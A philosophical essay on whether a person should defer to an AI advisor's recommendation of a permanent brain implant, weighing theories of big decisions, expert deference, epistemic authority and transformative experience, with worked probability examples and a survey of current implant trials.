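# Whether to defer to AI advice on irreversible changes to oneself

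## The decision and the case for deferring

Self-modification is a deliberate change to one's own body or mind, for instance by an implant, a drug or a prosthesis. Some self-modifications are permanent, and a person considering one will usually want advice. If the advice comes from an AI system that seems to understand more than she does, she has to decide how much weight to give it. She may defer, which means letting the advisor's verdict replace her own judgement about what to believe or do. Or she may treat the verdict as one consideration alongside her own values, which may count clearly against the change or give no clear guidance.

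A permanent change to the mind may alter the standards by which a person would judge the advice to make it. By contrast, someone who follows an AI system's advice about a mortgage will be much the same person when the results come in, and can judge the advice by them.

### Big decisions

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave an account of choices like this, a theme she had first treated some twenty years earlier in the essay *Opting*. She thought that decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, holds only for middle-sized decisions, just as Newton's mechanics holds for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. Her "small" decisions are those in which a person has no reason to prefer any option, such as choosing from a bowl of identical sweets. Her "big" decisions are personal ones that shape how the person's own life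 goes on, and she called making such a decision deliberately "opting".

*Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) lists four marks of opting from the 2006 paper: the decision is transformative, it is irreversible, the person makes it in full awareness, and the option she rejects casts a lingering shadow.

Ullmann-Margalit called opting "transformative" because the decision is likely to change a good part of what a person believes and wants, more or less at once. Every choice changes a person a little, but those changes add up gradually as she grows older. A new standard of living would not be enough to count as transformative, and neither would an accident or a death in the family, since the change has to come from the person's own choice.

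This awareness consists of two beliefs. The person believes that she has a real choice between workable alternatives, and that the choice will change her core and cannot be undone. Ullmann-Margalit used the term "converting" for cases where the first belief is missing. The convert feels that there is no other way, and tends to look back on the old life as wrong. She used "drifting" for cases where the person doesn't believe that anything large is at stake, and takes one modest step after another, seeing only in retrospect what they amounted to. Ji (2026) applies this distinction to AI advice in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. When a system ranks someone's options and presents one as the realistic or responsible one, the person can convert or drift while outwardly still appearing to choose.

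Most rejected options drop out of a person's life story, but some cast a shadow over it. Someone who could have been a concert pianist and became a mathematician may keep measuring her life against the one she turned down. The same can happen to a person who turns down a new life to keep the present one. She carries on as before, but she is now aware of the life she refused, and her old life may not be quite the same.

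These features make it hard to apply the usual account of rational choice, on which a choice is rational if it best satisfies the person's desires, given her beliefs, because opting replaces many of those desires and beliefs. Decision theory can handle ordinary learning, since a new observation changes some beliefs and the rest can be calculated from the old ones. But Ullmann-Margalit compared opting to a gestalt switch, in which a familiar drawing suddenly shows a different figure, and argued that the person cannot work out in advance what her new desires and beliefs will be. Ben-Menahem reports that Ullmann-Margalit called opting a gamble in the 2006 paper, because the person does not know who she will be when she judges the results.

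Ullmann-Margalit also argued more generally that our deepest commitments work like the axioms of a deductive system and so are not open to rational assessment. Ben-Menahem rejects this because nobody's beliefs have such a tidy structure, and people do revise their norms when they find the consequences disagreeable, much as scientists revise a theory that keeps failing its tests. This seems right, but the decision is still a gamble, because a person who can criticise her deepest values may be unable to foresee the values she would have after the change.

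Ullmann-Margalit claimed that there may be no *optimal* choice to make, but she did not conclude that people who opt are irrational, and she left open whether one can opt reasonably. One reasonable strategy she mentioned is to break the decision into small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and a professor can teach abroad for a term before accepting a chair there. She thought it sensible to take such steps when they are available, but noted that they aren't always.

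### Ana's implant

Suppose Ana is an amateur cellist. For some years she has asked an AI system for advice about her health, money and work, and the advice has served her well. The system now advises her to get a permanent brain implant. It predicts that her memory and reasoning will become much better, that she will lose most of her interest in music, and that she will be glad she got the implant. She cannot try a weaker version first.

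Ana does not currently want to become someone who leaves the cello in its case. In a milder version, she would like the better memory but is unsure how much the music should count against it. In both versions her decision has the features of opting, provided she recognizes what she is deciding and does not slide into it one appointment at a time.

The prediction that Ana will be glad concerns her later self, meaning Ana with the values she would hold after the operation. Her present self is Ana with the values she holds now. Later endorsement is the approval her later self would give to the change. The system predicts later endorsement, while her present self objects or hesitates.

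In another variant, the system advises Ana to change her body instead of her brain. A surgeon would replace a healthy hand with an artificial one that is stronger, more precise and never tires. The system predicts that her tastes and convictions will stay roughly the same. This may not be a big decision by Ullmann-Margalit's standard, since it leaves the core of what Ana believes and wants intact. But it is permanent, which makes it a useful comparison.

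### Two senses of "irreversible"

A change can be irreversible because nobody can restore the old state, or because the changed person would no longer want it back, even if it could be restored.

Ullmann-Margalit first discusses losing the means of return. After opting, a person eventually reaches a point where going back is impossible or ruinous. Ullmann-Margalit then argues that if the decision has changed the person's core, it may no longer make sense to speak of her "going back" on it. The person can wish herself back, but only in the way that one might wish to be a Rothschild. This is close to the case of a person who no longer wants the old state, but it differs because Ullmann-Margalit's person may still wish to return.

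A note in *Big Decisions* gives an example of this. A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had expected, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit left open whether he had chosen rightly, and asked who would be posing that question and on whose behalf anyone could answer it.

Either kind of irreversibility can occur without the other. If Ana gives up her hand and her values stay the same, she may regret it bitterly, but nobody can give the hand back. If a surgeon could remove the brain implant and completely restore her old mind, Ana would still never have it removed, because after the operation she has no wish to play. The main case involves both kinds, since the implant is permanent and the system predicts that she will not want it out.

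### Implants in late 2026

Nobody can yet buy the implant in Ana's story. Existing devices are for patients, and most of the patients who have them are in trials.

The best-known developer is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. *Restore independence through clinical trials*, Neuralink's page for prospective participants, lists one trial in which people with quadriplegia control a computer or a robotic arm, and another that aims to turn thought into speech for people with severe difficulty speaking. The page also states that the devices are investigational and lack approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or any other regulator. On 25 November 2026 the company announced that the FDA had cleared it to begin a "pivotal" trial, a more advanced stage of testing, in people with the degenerative nerve disease ALS. According to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for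 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), this clearance allows Neuralink to test the device but not yet to sell it. Neuralink puts the number of participants so far at a little over thirty. The UK regulator has also allowed the implant only for the study there, according to UCLH (2025), the London hospital group that runs it.

In March 2026 China's regulator approved the sale of an implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, the first invasive brain-computer interface to reach the market. *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (ECNS, 2026) reports that patients must be between 18 and 60, have a spinal cord injury in the neck diagnosed more than a year ago, and be unable to grasp but still have some use of the upper arm. Electrodes above the brain's outer membrane pick up signals, and software turns them into the movements of an air-driven glove. *China's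 BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first commercial operation took place in Shanghai on 13 July, on a man whose hands had been impaired since a car accident ten years earlier. In Europe, the company Science Corp may now sell an eye implant to blind patients, according to *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026).

All of these devices are meant to restore something lost to illness or injury. None is meant to sharpen a healthy person's memory or replace a working hand. The Chinese glove, for example, helps people with a hand that cannot grasp.

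Some of the people building implants want healthy people to have them. *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, hopes to see one in an "otherwise healthy" person by 2030. Musk has talked of giving blind patients "perhaps superhuman vision", and Vance's *The Merge*, a long magazine account of the company and its first patient, describes him as believing that humans and machines will become one. Seo and Musk have a product to sell, however, and the FDA has so far permitted implants only for patients with severe neurological conditions. The advisor in Ana's story is closer to reality than the implant. Ji argues that AI systems already influence people's everyday choices and how they imagine a career or a vocation.

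### The argument for deferring

Ana's reasons for doing as the system advises can be set out as an argument with five premises. In her words:

1. The advisor foresees the outcome better than I do.
2. It judges better than I do whether that outcome is good for me.
3. I can tell that it is competent and honest.
4. Nothing of weight is lost by acting on its verdict.
5. Permanence demands nothing beyond premises 1 to 4.

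So I should do as it advises.

The argument requires only that the advisor be better than Ana at making this decision, not that it be perfect. Premises 1 to 3 are meant to show that the system's verdict is more likely to be right than hers, and that she can know this. Premises 4 and 5 rule out other reasons not to defer. Someone who rejects one of the five premises can still count the verdict as evidence, perhaps strong evidence, and make up her own mind.

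The claim about foresight draws on how little Ana has to go on. Ullmann-Margalit remarked that big decisions are so infrequent that we can hardly learn to make them from experience. Yet a thing can be rare in each life and common in a population, as she later noted of marriage. If other people have had the implant, the advisor may hold records of thousands of them, and be able to say how many keen musicians stopped playing and how many of those were sorry. Ana has one case to study, her own, and it has not happened yet. (Whether records could also tell her what the change would be *like* is a question that L. A. Paul made famous under the name of transformative experience, an idea for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* names Ullmann-Margalit as a forerunner.)

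An advisor who could foresee Ana's life after the change might also judge better than she could whether that life would be good. Sunstein (2023) argues in *Deciding to Opt* that if a person's preferences will differ according to what she chooses, she cannot settle the matter by asking which choice satisfies her preferences. She has to ask which choice would make her life better, and that depends on things like pleasure, purpose and the variety of her experience. Somebody else may know more about those than she does. Ana must also judge from within her present outlook, which Ullmann-Margalit called a "prison", and she may not judge fairly even within it. *Big Decisions* retells a story about Phoebe Ellsworth, who drew up a balance sheet of reasons when she was considering a post at another university. Halfway through, she saw that it wasn't favoring the option she wanted, and started looking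 for more pluses for that side. An advisor with no stake in the cello would not be tempted to do this.

Ana can plausibly recognise a good advisor because she has years of the system's forecasts to compare with what happened. It told her when it was unsure, and she has never caught it in a lie. Most patients know less about their surgeon. Ana's confidence does not look foolish, though how well people in general judge the AI advice they receive is a separate empirical question.

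The idea that Ana loses nothing important by acting on the verdict fits much of ordinary life. A patient who takes an antibiotic on her doctor's word recovers just as well as one who has read the trials. Ana also seems to keep control, since she chose this advisor, can ask it anything she likes, and nobody will operate without her consent. If her aim is a good life afterwards, it is hard to see why she should also need to work out the answer herself.

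On the case for deferring, permanence is no reason for extra caution, although most people feel that it is. A competent forecast covers the rest of Ana's life, so it already accounts for the fact that she cannot go back and for the probability of any regret she might feel. Asking for an extra margin would count the same risk twice. Refusing also has lasting effects. Ben-Menahem, borrowing a point from William James, notes that decisions of this size are forced, because declining is just as momentous as accepting. If the system is right and Ana refuses, she loses years with a better mind that she cannot get back.

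## What it is to defer to someone who knows better

Once the system has recommended the implant, Ana can weigh the recommendation as evidence alongside what she already believes. She can instead adopt the system's estimate of the probability that the implant would be good for her. Or she can let the recommendation replace her own reasons, which philosophers call preemption. The argument for deferring requires more than weighing, because someone who weighs the recommendation fairly may still refuse the implant.

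### The recommendation as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose Ana starts with a probability of 0.3 that the implant would be good for her. She believes that the system recommends 80% of the changes that would be good for the person who asks, and 20% of those that would be bad. Her new probability is then:

P(good | recommended) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

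Of a thousand people in her position, the implant would be good for 300, and the system recommends it to 240 of those. It would be bad for the other 700, and the system recommends it to 140 of those. So 380 people hear the recommendation, and it is good advice for 240 of them.

Now suppose the system recommends 50% of the bad changes instead of 20%. Then 350 of the 700 hear the recommendation too, and Ana's probability rises only to 240/590, or about 0.41. She hears the same words in both cases. The difference lies in how often the system approves changes that it ought to reject, and Ana cannot learn that from the good advice it has given her. (Neither figure settles what she should do, since that also depends on how much she stands to gain or lose.)

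*Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) raises several problems for this way of using advice. The method requires a person to have probabilities, in advance, for every report that any expert might make, and it gives her own uninformed opinion a lasting influence. If a weather app gives a 30% chance of a hurricane in London, someone who has never thought about London hurricanes still has to start from her own prior estimate, and it is unclear why that estimate should matter. Ana's 0.3, however, should probably count if it comes from twenty years of knowing what music does for her, though perhaps not if it comes from a dread of hospitals.

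### Adopting the advisor's probability

Ana's own starting point drops out if she adopts the system's probability. The formal rule is:

P(A | the advisor's probability for A is r) = r

On the supposition that the advisor gives claim A a probability of r, the person who defers gives it r as well. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) illustrates the rule with Elga's local weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, so is his. Likewise, if the system gives a probability of 0.9 to the implant being good for Ana, Ana moves from 0.3 to 0.9.

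One defence of the rule appeals to calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 40% of the days for which she forecast a 40% chance, and likewise for her other forecasts. Anyone who knows she is well calibrated has good reason to adopt her probabilities. Roussos adds that this can be sensible even when the expert's calibration is imperfect, because we often don't know whether her probabilities are too high or too low and would do worse by ourselves.

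Roussos proposes that a person who defers to an expert first set her probability to the expert's and then update her other beliefs to match, using a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.7 that Ana will give up the cello. She thinks she would lose touch with the other members of her quartet with probability 0.9 if she gave it up, and 0.1 if she didn't. She keeps these two probabilities of her own when she adopts the system's 0.7, so her new probability of losing touch with them is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

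Elga points out that someone who follows the rule defers to the forecaster in two ways. He trusts her information, because he thinks she knows everything relevant that he knows and more. He also trusts her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. A forecaster can deserve one kind of trust without the other. She may have all the data but draw the wrong conclusions because she is drunk, or she may reason perfectly but not know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. Philosophers usually credit this distinction to Ned Hall as well. Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004) concerns the principle that links objective chance to rational belief.

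If the forecaster lacks only information, Elga thinks one should still be guided by her, but by what she would believe if she knew about the cloud-seeding. He calls an advisor whom one treats in this way a "guru". The rule becomes:

P(A | the advisor's probabilities are P′) = P′(A | X)

Here X is whatever the person knows that the advisor doesn't. Suppose Ana has never told the system that the quartet are almost the only people she sees outside work. She should want its probability *given* that fact, which she can get by typing the fact in. But she may not be able to put everything she knows into words. If she cannot convey what playing is like for her, she cannot get a probability from the system that takes it into account.

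Elga thinks that complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster were confident of snow, he would be too, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. This is sensible with forecasters but less clearly sensible with an advisor that understands more than Ana does, because some of its best advice may sound absurd to her. If she discounts everything that surprises her, she loses some of the benefit of asking it.

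The rule also has technical problems. Suppose Ana consults a neurologist, who gives the implant 0.2 where the system gives it 0.9. Roussos notes that if she applies the rule to each in turn, she ends up with whichever number she heard last. A natural remedy is to adopt an expert's number when it is the only one she has, and to average the two when they disagree. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* argues that nobody can follow this policy and keep their probabilities consistent.

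The rule also fails for experts who are unsure that they are experts. Suppose Ana wants to defer to whichever advisor is the real expert, and the system gives only a 0.8 probability that it is that expert. If Ana supposes that it is, she must give that claim a probability of 1, but deferring to the system would require her to give it 0.8. *Deference done better* treats this as a general failing of the usual rules, and proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of one's own. This is demanding because it covers every decision. Ana might gladly use the system's opinions to choose a surgeon, but not to decide whether to have surgery.

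### Letting the verdict replace one's reasons

The strictest form of deference comes from political philosophy. In the 1980s Joseph Raz asked when one person has legitimate authority over another. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to establish this authority is to show that the subject will better act on the reasons she already has by following the authority's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. According to his preemption thesis, the directive then replaces those reasons. She should not add it to them, because a good directive already reflects them and she would be counting them twice.

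Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Lackey (2018) explains the extension and argues against it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. On Zagzebski's view, I may take someone's belief as authoritative if I conscientiously judge that believing what she believes is more likely to get me to the truth than working the matter out myself, or that it is more likely to give me a belief that survives my own careful reflection. I still have my other reasons, but I no longer weigh them when deciding what to believe. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is in a hurry, but doesn't weigh that against the law.

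The main support for preemption is an argument from track records. Suppose Ana and the system answer a hundred yes-or-no questions. She gets 60 right, the system gets 90 right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 42 questions, with the system right on 36 of these and Ana on 6. If she always follows the system, she scores 90. If she instead weighs its answers against her own and overrules it in a third of the disagreements, with no special skill at choosing which, she gains 2 correct answers, loses 12, and scores 80. Raz concluded that only full preemption would bring her up to the authority's level.

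Zagzebski also cited a laboratory experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one flashes otherwise. Rats learn to always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on 75% of the trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time.

### Lackey's objections

Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. On the view that an authority's word replaces one's own reasons, everything else she knows about women's moral capacities no longer counts, and it is rational for her to believe him. Lackey considers this a serious fault in the view. Zagzebski replies to such worries with the example of a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority, because she trusts her belief that he is one less than her belief that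 she should not take that many pills.

Lackey doesn't think this helps. Members of many groups hear outrageous claims from a leader and keep trusting him, and Zagzebski has to grant that they believe him rationally. Besides, the patient can recognise the prescription as absurd only by comparing it with what else she knows about pills, which looks just like the weighing that preemption rules out.

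Lackey also argues that preemption leaves a person with little else to base her judgment on if she later loses faith in the authority, because she has stopped listening to opposing views and collecting evidence. Ana could lose faith in the authority after the operation, when it would be too late to decide against it.

In Lackey's view, the track-record argument also fails. Ana could match the system's score of 90 without replacing any of her own reasons, by giving its verdict so much weight that it always outweighs them. She might even beat it. If she followed the system except where she *knew* it was wrong, and could spot 3 of the 6 questions that it gets wrong and she gets right, she would score 93.

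This last reply is correct, but it depends on Ana being able to tell when to overrule the system. With yes-or-no questions, overruling it improves her accuracy only if she is right more than half the time when she does so. Raz's argument assumed that she had no further information to help her choose when to do this. Lackey herself describes someone who would choose badly. This person knows she is poor at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If she weighs the colleague's word against her own impressions, she may do so in a sexist way. Ana has a similar worry, since her devotion to music could affect how she weighs the advice to give it up.

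Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann have since defended a version of preemption. They argue that when I learn that someone far more reliable has considered a question, I also learn that my own assessment of it is a poor guide. This discredits my reasons in the same way that evidence ordinarily discredits other evidence, so their version doesn't need Zagzebski's claim that an authority's word is a special kind of reason. But it supports deference only to the extent that the advisor actually is more reliable on the question at hand.

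Lackey proposes that we treat experts as sources of guidance rather than as authorities, and weigh their guidance with everything else we know. Jurors already do this when each side in a trial calls its own expert. Reliability still matters on this view, but so does the ability to explain. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely on a competent colleague's word. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is true, but she still shouldn't assert it flatly as his doctor, because she couldn't answer any questions about it.

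### AI Preemptionism

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends the dispute to AI systems, using a definition of epistemic authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Roughly, an authority is in a much better position than you to find things out in some field and is able and prepared to help you do so, and you correctly recognize this. Some philosophers also require an authority to have beliefs and to communicate reasons, which might exclude machines. Lange argues that this requirement must be mistaken, because some AI systems already plainly do the job of an authority. In some narrow fields they make fewer errors than human specialists and find patterns in data that no person could. Users often cannot follow how these systems reach their results, but the same is often true of patients and their doctors.

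Lange uses "AI Preemptionism" for the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The view is tempting because machines don't get tired and can improve faster than any human expert. Lange adds that they operate without social or economic pressures. That last claim is hard to accept for an advisor like Ana's, since the company behind it might profit from its recommendations.

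Lange rejects AI Preemptionism, on the ground that the familiar objections to preemption grow stronger when the authority is a machine:

- Any authority can overlook a reason that a layperson has. When a system has a long record of success, its users are likely to assume that it has already considered their reasons, and so they won't mention them.
- Lackey worried about closed communities whose members can no longer question their leaders. AI systems can also shape what their users read, and so influence the standards by which those users might come to doubt them. The usual warning signs, such as hesitation, may be missing.
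- A person who gives up her own grounds for a belief normally gets an expert's grounds in exchange. A system that returns a bare verdict leaves her with none.

The points about hesitation and bare verdicts fit a program that classifies X-rays better than the system Ana uses, which indicates when its answers are uncertain and gives reasons if she asks. Even so, the reasons it gives her may not be what produced the recommendation. The worry about overlooked reasons applies fully to her, because after years of good advice she could easily assume that the system had taken the quartet into account.

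Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, which treats the system's output as a strong reason alongside the user's own. The user withholds or reconsiders deference if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, if there are signs of bias or repeated error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. Otherwise she defers. Despite its name, the view is in practice closer to Lackey's policy of following an authority except in specified cases than to weighing evidence, and the user has to recognise those cases. Lange also thinks that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities, though some tools for reading medical images come close.

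### Three claims in one recommendation

Lange's condition about the field in which a system has proved itself matters most for Ana, because the advice "Get the implant" combines three kinds of claim. The first concerns surgery and function: how likely an infection is, how far her memory will improve, and whether she will still practise. The second concerns how her life will feel, for example whether she will be content or restless in the evenings when she used to play. The third is that life with the implant would be better for her than the life she has. Ana could accept every surgical forecast and agree that she will feel content, but still deny that she would be better off.

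A track record compares what an advisor predicted with what happened. This is easy for infections, because even people with very different views can agree on whether a wound became infected. For feelings, there are at least the reports of people who have had the implant. But to check a verdict that someone's life became *better*, people first have to decide what makes a life better, and the record then shows only how well the advisor's verdicts fit that standard. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's remark that experts are easiest to identify where we have an independent check on who is getting things right, and that we have none for moral expertise. Ana's question is about her own good, not morality, but she has no independent check either.

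The system may already have a record on this kind of question. If it advised her to change jobs, for example, and she agrees that her life improved, she should be more confident that it understands what she cares about. But she judged the new job by values she held both before and after the move, so the record supports the system's verdicts about what is better by her current values, and by those values the implant looks bad.

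The system may still have a lot of relevant information. Lackey reports that Alvin Goldman distinguishes the primary questions of a subject from secondary questions about the evidence and arguments. An advisor could know every argument about what makes a life go well, and explain them clearly to Ana, without being more reliable than she is about which life would be better for her.

This can matter a great deal, as with the earlier system that recommends 80% of good changes and 50% of bad ones. Suppose that 40% of the bad changes are bad because the surgery or the device fails, and that the system predicts these failures so well that it recommends only 5% of those changes. The other 60% work as designed but leave the person with a worse life. The system cannot tell these from the good changes, so it recommends 80% of them too. The share of all bad changes it recommends is then 0.4 × 0.05 +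 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.5, or half.

If Ana looked only at the system's surgical record, she might assume that it recommends 5% of bad changes of every kind. She would then calculate the probability that the change is good as 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035), or about 0.87. The correct figure is 0.41, up from 0.3 only because the recommendation nearly rules out technical failure. The odds of a good change against one that works but makes her life worse remain five to seven.

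Ana's record with the system is more useful for the decision about the artificial hand. If her values stay much as they are, she would judge life with the new hand by the same standards she used to judge the system's earlier advice.

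## Can anyone know beforehand what the change would be like?

Premise 1 of the argument for deferring is that the advisor foresees the outcome better than Ana does. This is easy to accept for the risk of infection or how often she will still practise in five years, but much less clear for how life with the implant would feel to her. L. A. Paul has argued that nobody can know what certain changes are like before going through them, and that a person therefore cannot weigh such a change against the life she already has. If Paul is right, a system with flawless medical records may have little to tell Ana about how life with the implant would feel, which is what she most wants to know.

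### Paul's argument

One of Paul's examples is a brain chip that gives its owner an entirely new sense, as different from hearing as hearing is from sight. Suppose someone offers you the chip. The standard way to decide is to give each possible outcome a number for how much you would value it (its utility), multiply each number by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. If the chip has a 90% chance of working and otherwise does nothing, the expected utility of accepting it is:

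0.9 × U(life with the new sense) + 0.1 × U(life as it is)

You know roughly how much you value your life as it is. Paul's argument is that you cannot fill in the other number:

1. To choose rationally in the standard way, you must be able to estimate how much you would value each outcome.
2. How much you would value life with the new sense depends largely on what it is like to have it.
3. You can learn what a new kind of experience is like only by having it.
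4. So you cannot estimate the value of life with the new sense before you get the chip.
5. So you cannot rationally choose the chip in the standard way, and you cannot rationally decline it in that way either.

The argument therefore does not support saying no out of caution. A person who says no is comparing her present life with something she cannot put a value on, just like a person who says yes.

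The main support for step 3 comes from Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physics of colour, but she learns something when she first sees red. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, suggests trying to describe the sky without colour words, as you would have to for someone who had never seen colour. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. A transformative experience does both. Tasting a durian for the first time is only epistemically transformative, and the stakes are low.

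In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires. They tell you that they love it and would never go back, but that a mere human couldn't understand. Paul thinks relying on their word alone would be suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Her real cases include a man who has been deaf from birth, is at home in the Deaf community, and is considering a cochlear implant. However carefully he reflects, he cannot know what hearing would be like for him.

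Ana's implant is a less clear case than the chip. She already has a memory, and it works better on some days than others. She has also gone weeks without playing the cello, because of a broken wrist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several philosophers who think people can form a fair idea of a new experience from familiar ones, as someone who knows green and red grapes can guess what a yellow one will taste like. Paul answers that an experience isn't transformative *for someone* who already knows enough about it. That seems fair, but it means Ana has to ask how much of the change she can already imagine. She can probably imagine remembering more names. It is harder to imagine not caring about the cello, because she missed it while her wrist was broken.

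Even if Paul's argument works, it doesn't straightforwardly count against deferring. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, points out that it threatens decision theory only as a method of deliberation. Some theorists use decision theory just to evaluate choices. On their view, a man who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would have done so still chooses rationally if taking it has the highest expected utility for him. Similarly, Ana might pick the better option by following the system, although she couldn't have worked it out herself. But this helps her only if the system can find the number she is missing.

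### Learning the value from other people

Other people's reports are an obvious place to look for evidence of an experience's value. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) argues that someone who doesn't know what an experience is like may still be able to estimate its value. In the paper's main example, a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have been inside, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she can reasonably expect to value the experience too, and since entry is free, she should go in.

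The same holds for bad experiences. Most of us don't know what extreme torture is like, but we can rationally refuse to be tortured in exchange for a couple of dollars. Dougherty and colleagues note that two people can value the same experience differently. Mary might prefer the taste of sugar to salt, while her prison guard prefers salt. So what an experience is like is separate from how much someone values it, and a person can have evidence about one without having evidence about the other.

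They also object that Paul's argument would make decision theory inapplicable to nearly every decision, since nearly every decision carries some chance of a new experience. If Mary accepts a date, for example, there is some small chance that she will eventually become a parent. If she cannot assign a value to parenthood, she cannot calculate the expected utility of going on the date either.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony*, argues that it is possible to imagine parenthood beforehand, and that even if it weren't, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what parents say about its value. She also considers the separate worry that parents' gladness about their children makes them unreliable witnesses, and concludes that it is generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their own lives.

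Reports about big changes are rarely as uniform as those about the Mystery Closet. Pettigrew shows how to use mixed reports by treating uncertainty about one's own utilities like uncertainty about anything else. Suppose you are considering whether to adopt a child and know that your application would succeed. You learn that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. You then divide the outcome "I become a parent" into three outcomes, one for each of these values, and use the percentages as your probabilities:

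0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If remaining childless has a utility of 0, adopting has a slightly lower expected utility. You have every number needed for this calculation, even though you still don't know what being a parent is like.

The method can also handle uncertainty about one's values and about the world at the same time. In *Transformative experiences and choosing when you don't know what you value* (2023), Pettigrew considers someone who is unsure which of two sets of utilities is hers. In one set, parenthood is worth 1 whatever happens, and in the other it is worth 25 if things turn out one way and −7 if they turn out another. If all four combinations of utilities and outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility of parenthood is (1 + 1 + 25 − 7) / 4 = 5, compared with 0 for remaining child-free.

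This seems to me a good answer to the claim that deliberation cannot even start, but it leaves open whose reports to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss in which 50% of people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't ruled out declining one does not know that her own chance is 50%. Ana has the same problem if 80% of all recipients are content with the implant but far fewer of the serious musicians are. An advisor with a large set of records could search for the traits that make a difference, which Ana cannot do by talking to a few recipients. But the more closely it matches recipients to her, the fewer records it will have to work with.

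### Alienation from one's own choice

Paul accepts that a person can form probabilities in this way, but thinks something goes wrong when the person uses them to decide. When you choose between chocolate and strawberry ice cream, you remember how each tastes and imagine eating it, but when you set your probabilities for parenthood by a survey, you use facts about how much other people value being parents. In a passage Pettigrew quotes from the 2014 book, Paul says that deciding this way would mean giving up our authenticity, and warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

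*Becoming a Vampire* makes the point more mildly. In it, Paul grants that people can learn from science and from friends, and that they can decide impersonally, using facts about how people in general respond. She finds this unsatisfying because the decision is about one's own future, and most people want to make it by thinking about what that future would be like for them. She proposes that people choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become. Someone who values discovery for its own sake can accept the chip for that reason, without knowing whether she will enjoy it.

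This proposal doesn't help Ana much, because she has no particular wish to find out who she would be without music. Paul's complaint about surveys, even if correct, concerns how a person arrives at her choice. It gives no reason to think that a forecast based on other people will be wrong, so it doesn't undermine premise 1, although it may count against the later premise that nothing important is lost by acting on a verdict.

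Ana can also use the forecast without leaving out her own perspective. If she believes the system's prediction that she will be content and never play again, she can still use her present values to judge whether she wants to be content in that way. No forecast can settle whether those values or her later ones should decide the matter.

### Villiger's dilemma for AI prediction

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that even an AI system that had studied Ana closely could not answer the complaint about other people's values by predicting what she herself would value. He claims that the right data do not exist for transformative choices. He sets aside biased and inaccurate systems, and assumes that an AI draws the correct conclusions from whatever data exist and that its users can roughly judge how accurate those conclusions are.

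Predicting how much Ana would value life with the implant is harder than predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. A system that predicts reoffending uses records of what earlier prisoners were like and whether they reoffended, and it outputs a probability that anyone can interpret. A system for Ana would need records of how much earlier recipients valued life with the implant, but these utilities have no natural zero or unit. A utility is like a temperature of "20 degrees", which means little until we know whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can convert between those scales because we know two fixed points on both, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. To convert another person's utilities into Ana's, we would need two points where their scales match, and Villiger thinks none seem to be available.

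This matters even in Pettigrew's simple example. If the unhappy parents' utility is −8 instead of −12, the expected utility of adopting rises from −0.8 to 0.4, and the recommendation changes from not adopting to adopting. A reader cannot work out which utility to use from a survey showing that 30% of parents are unhappy.

Researchers can ask for ratings instead, say from 1 for "extremely unliked" to 7 for "extremely liked". Villiger replies that the steps between ratings may not be equal, that people may understand the labels differently, and that how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value. A system could also predict choices rather than values, as Netflix does when it recommends films. But people's choices reveal what is best for them only if they know what that is, and in a transformative choice they don't.

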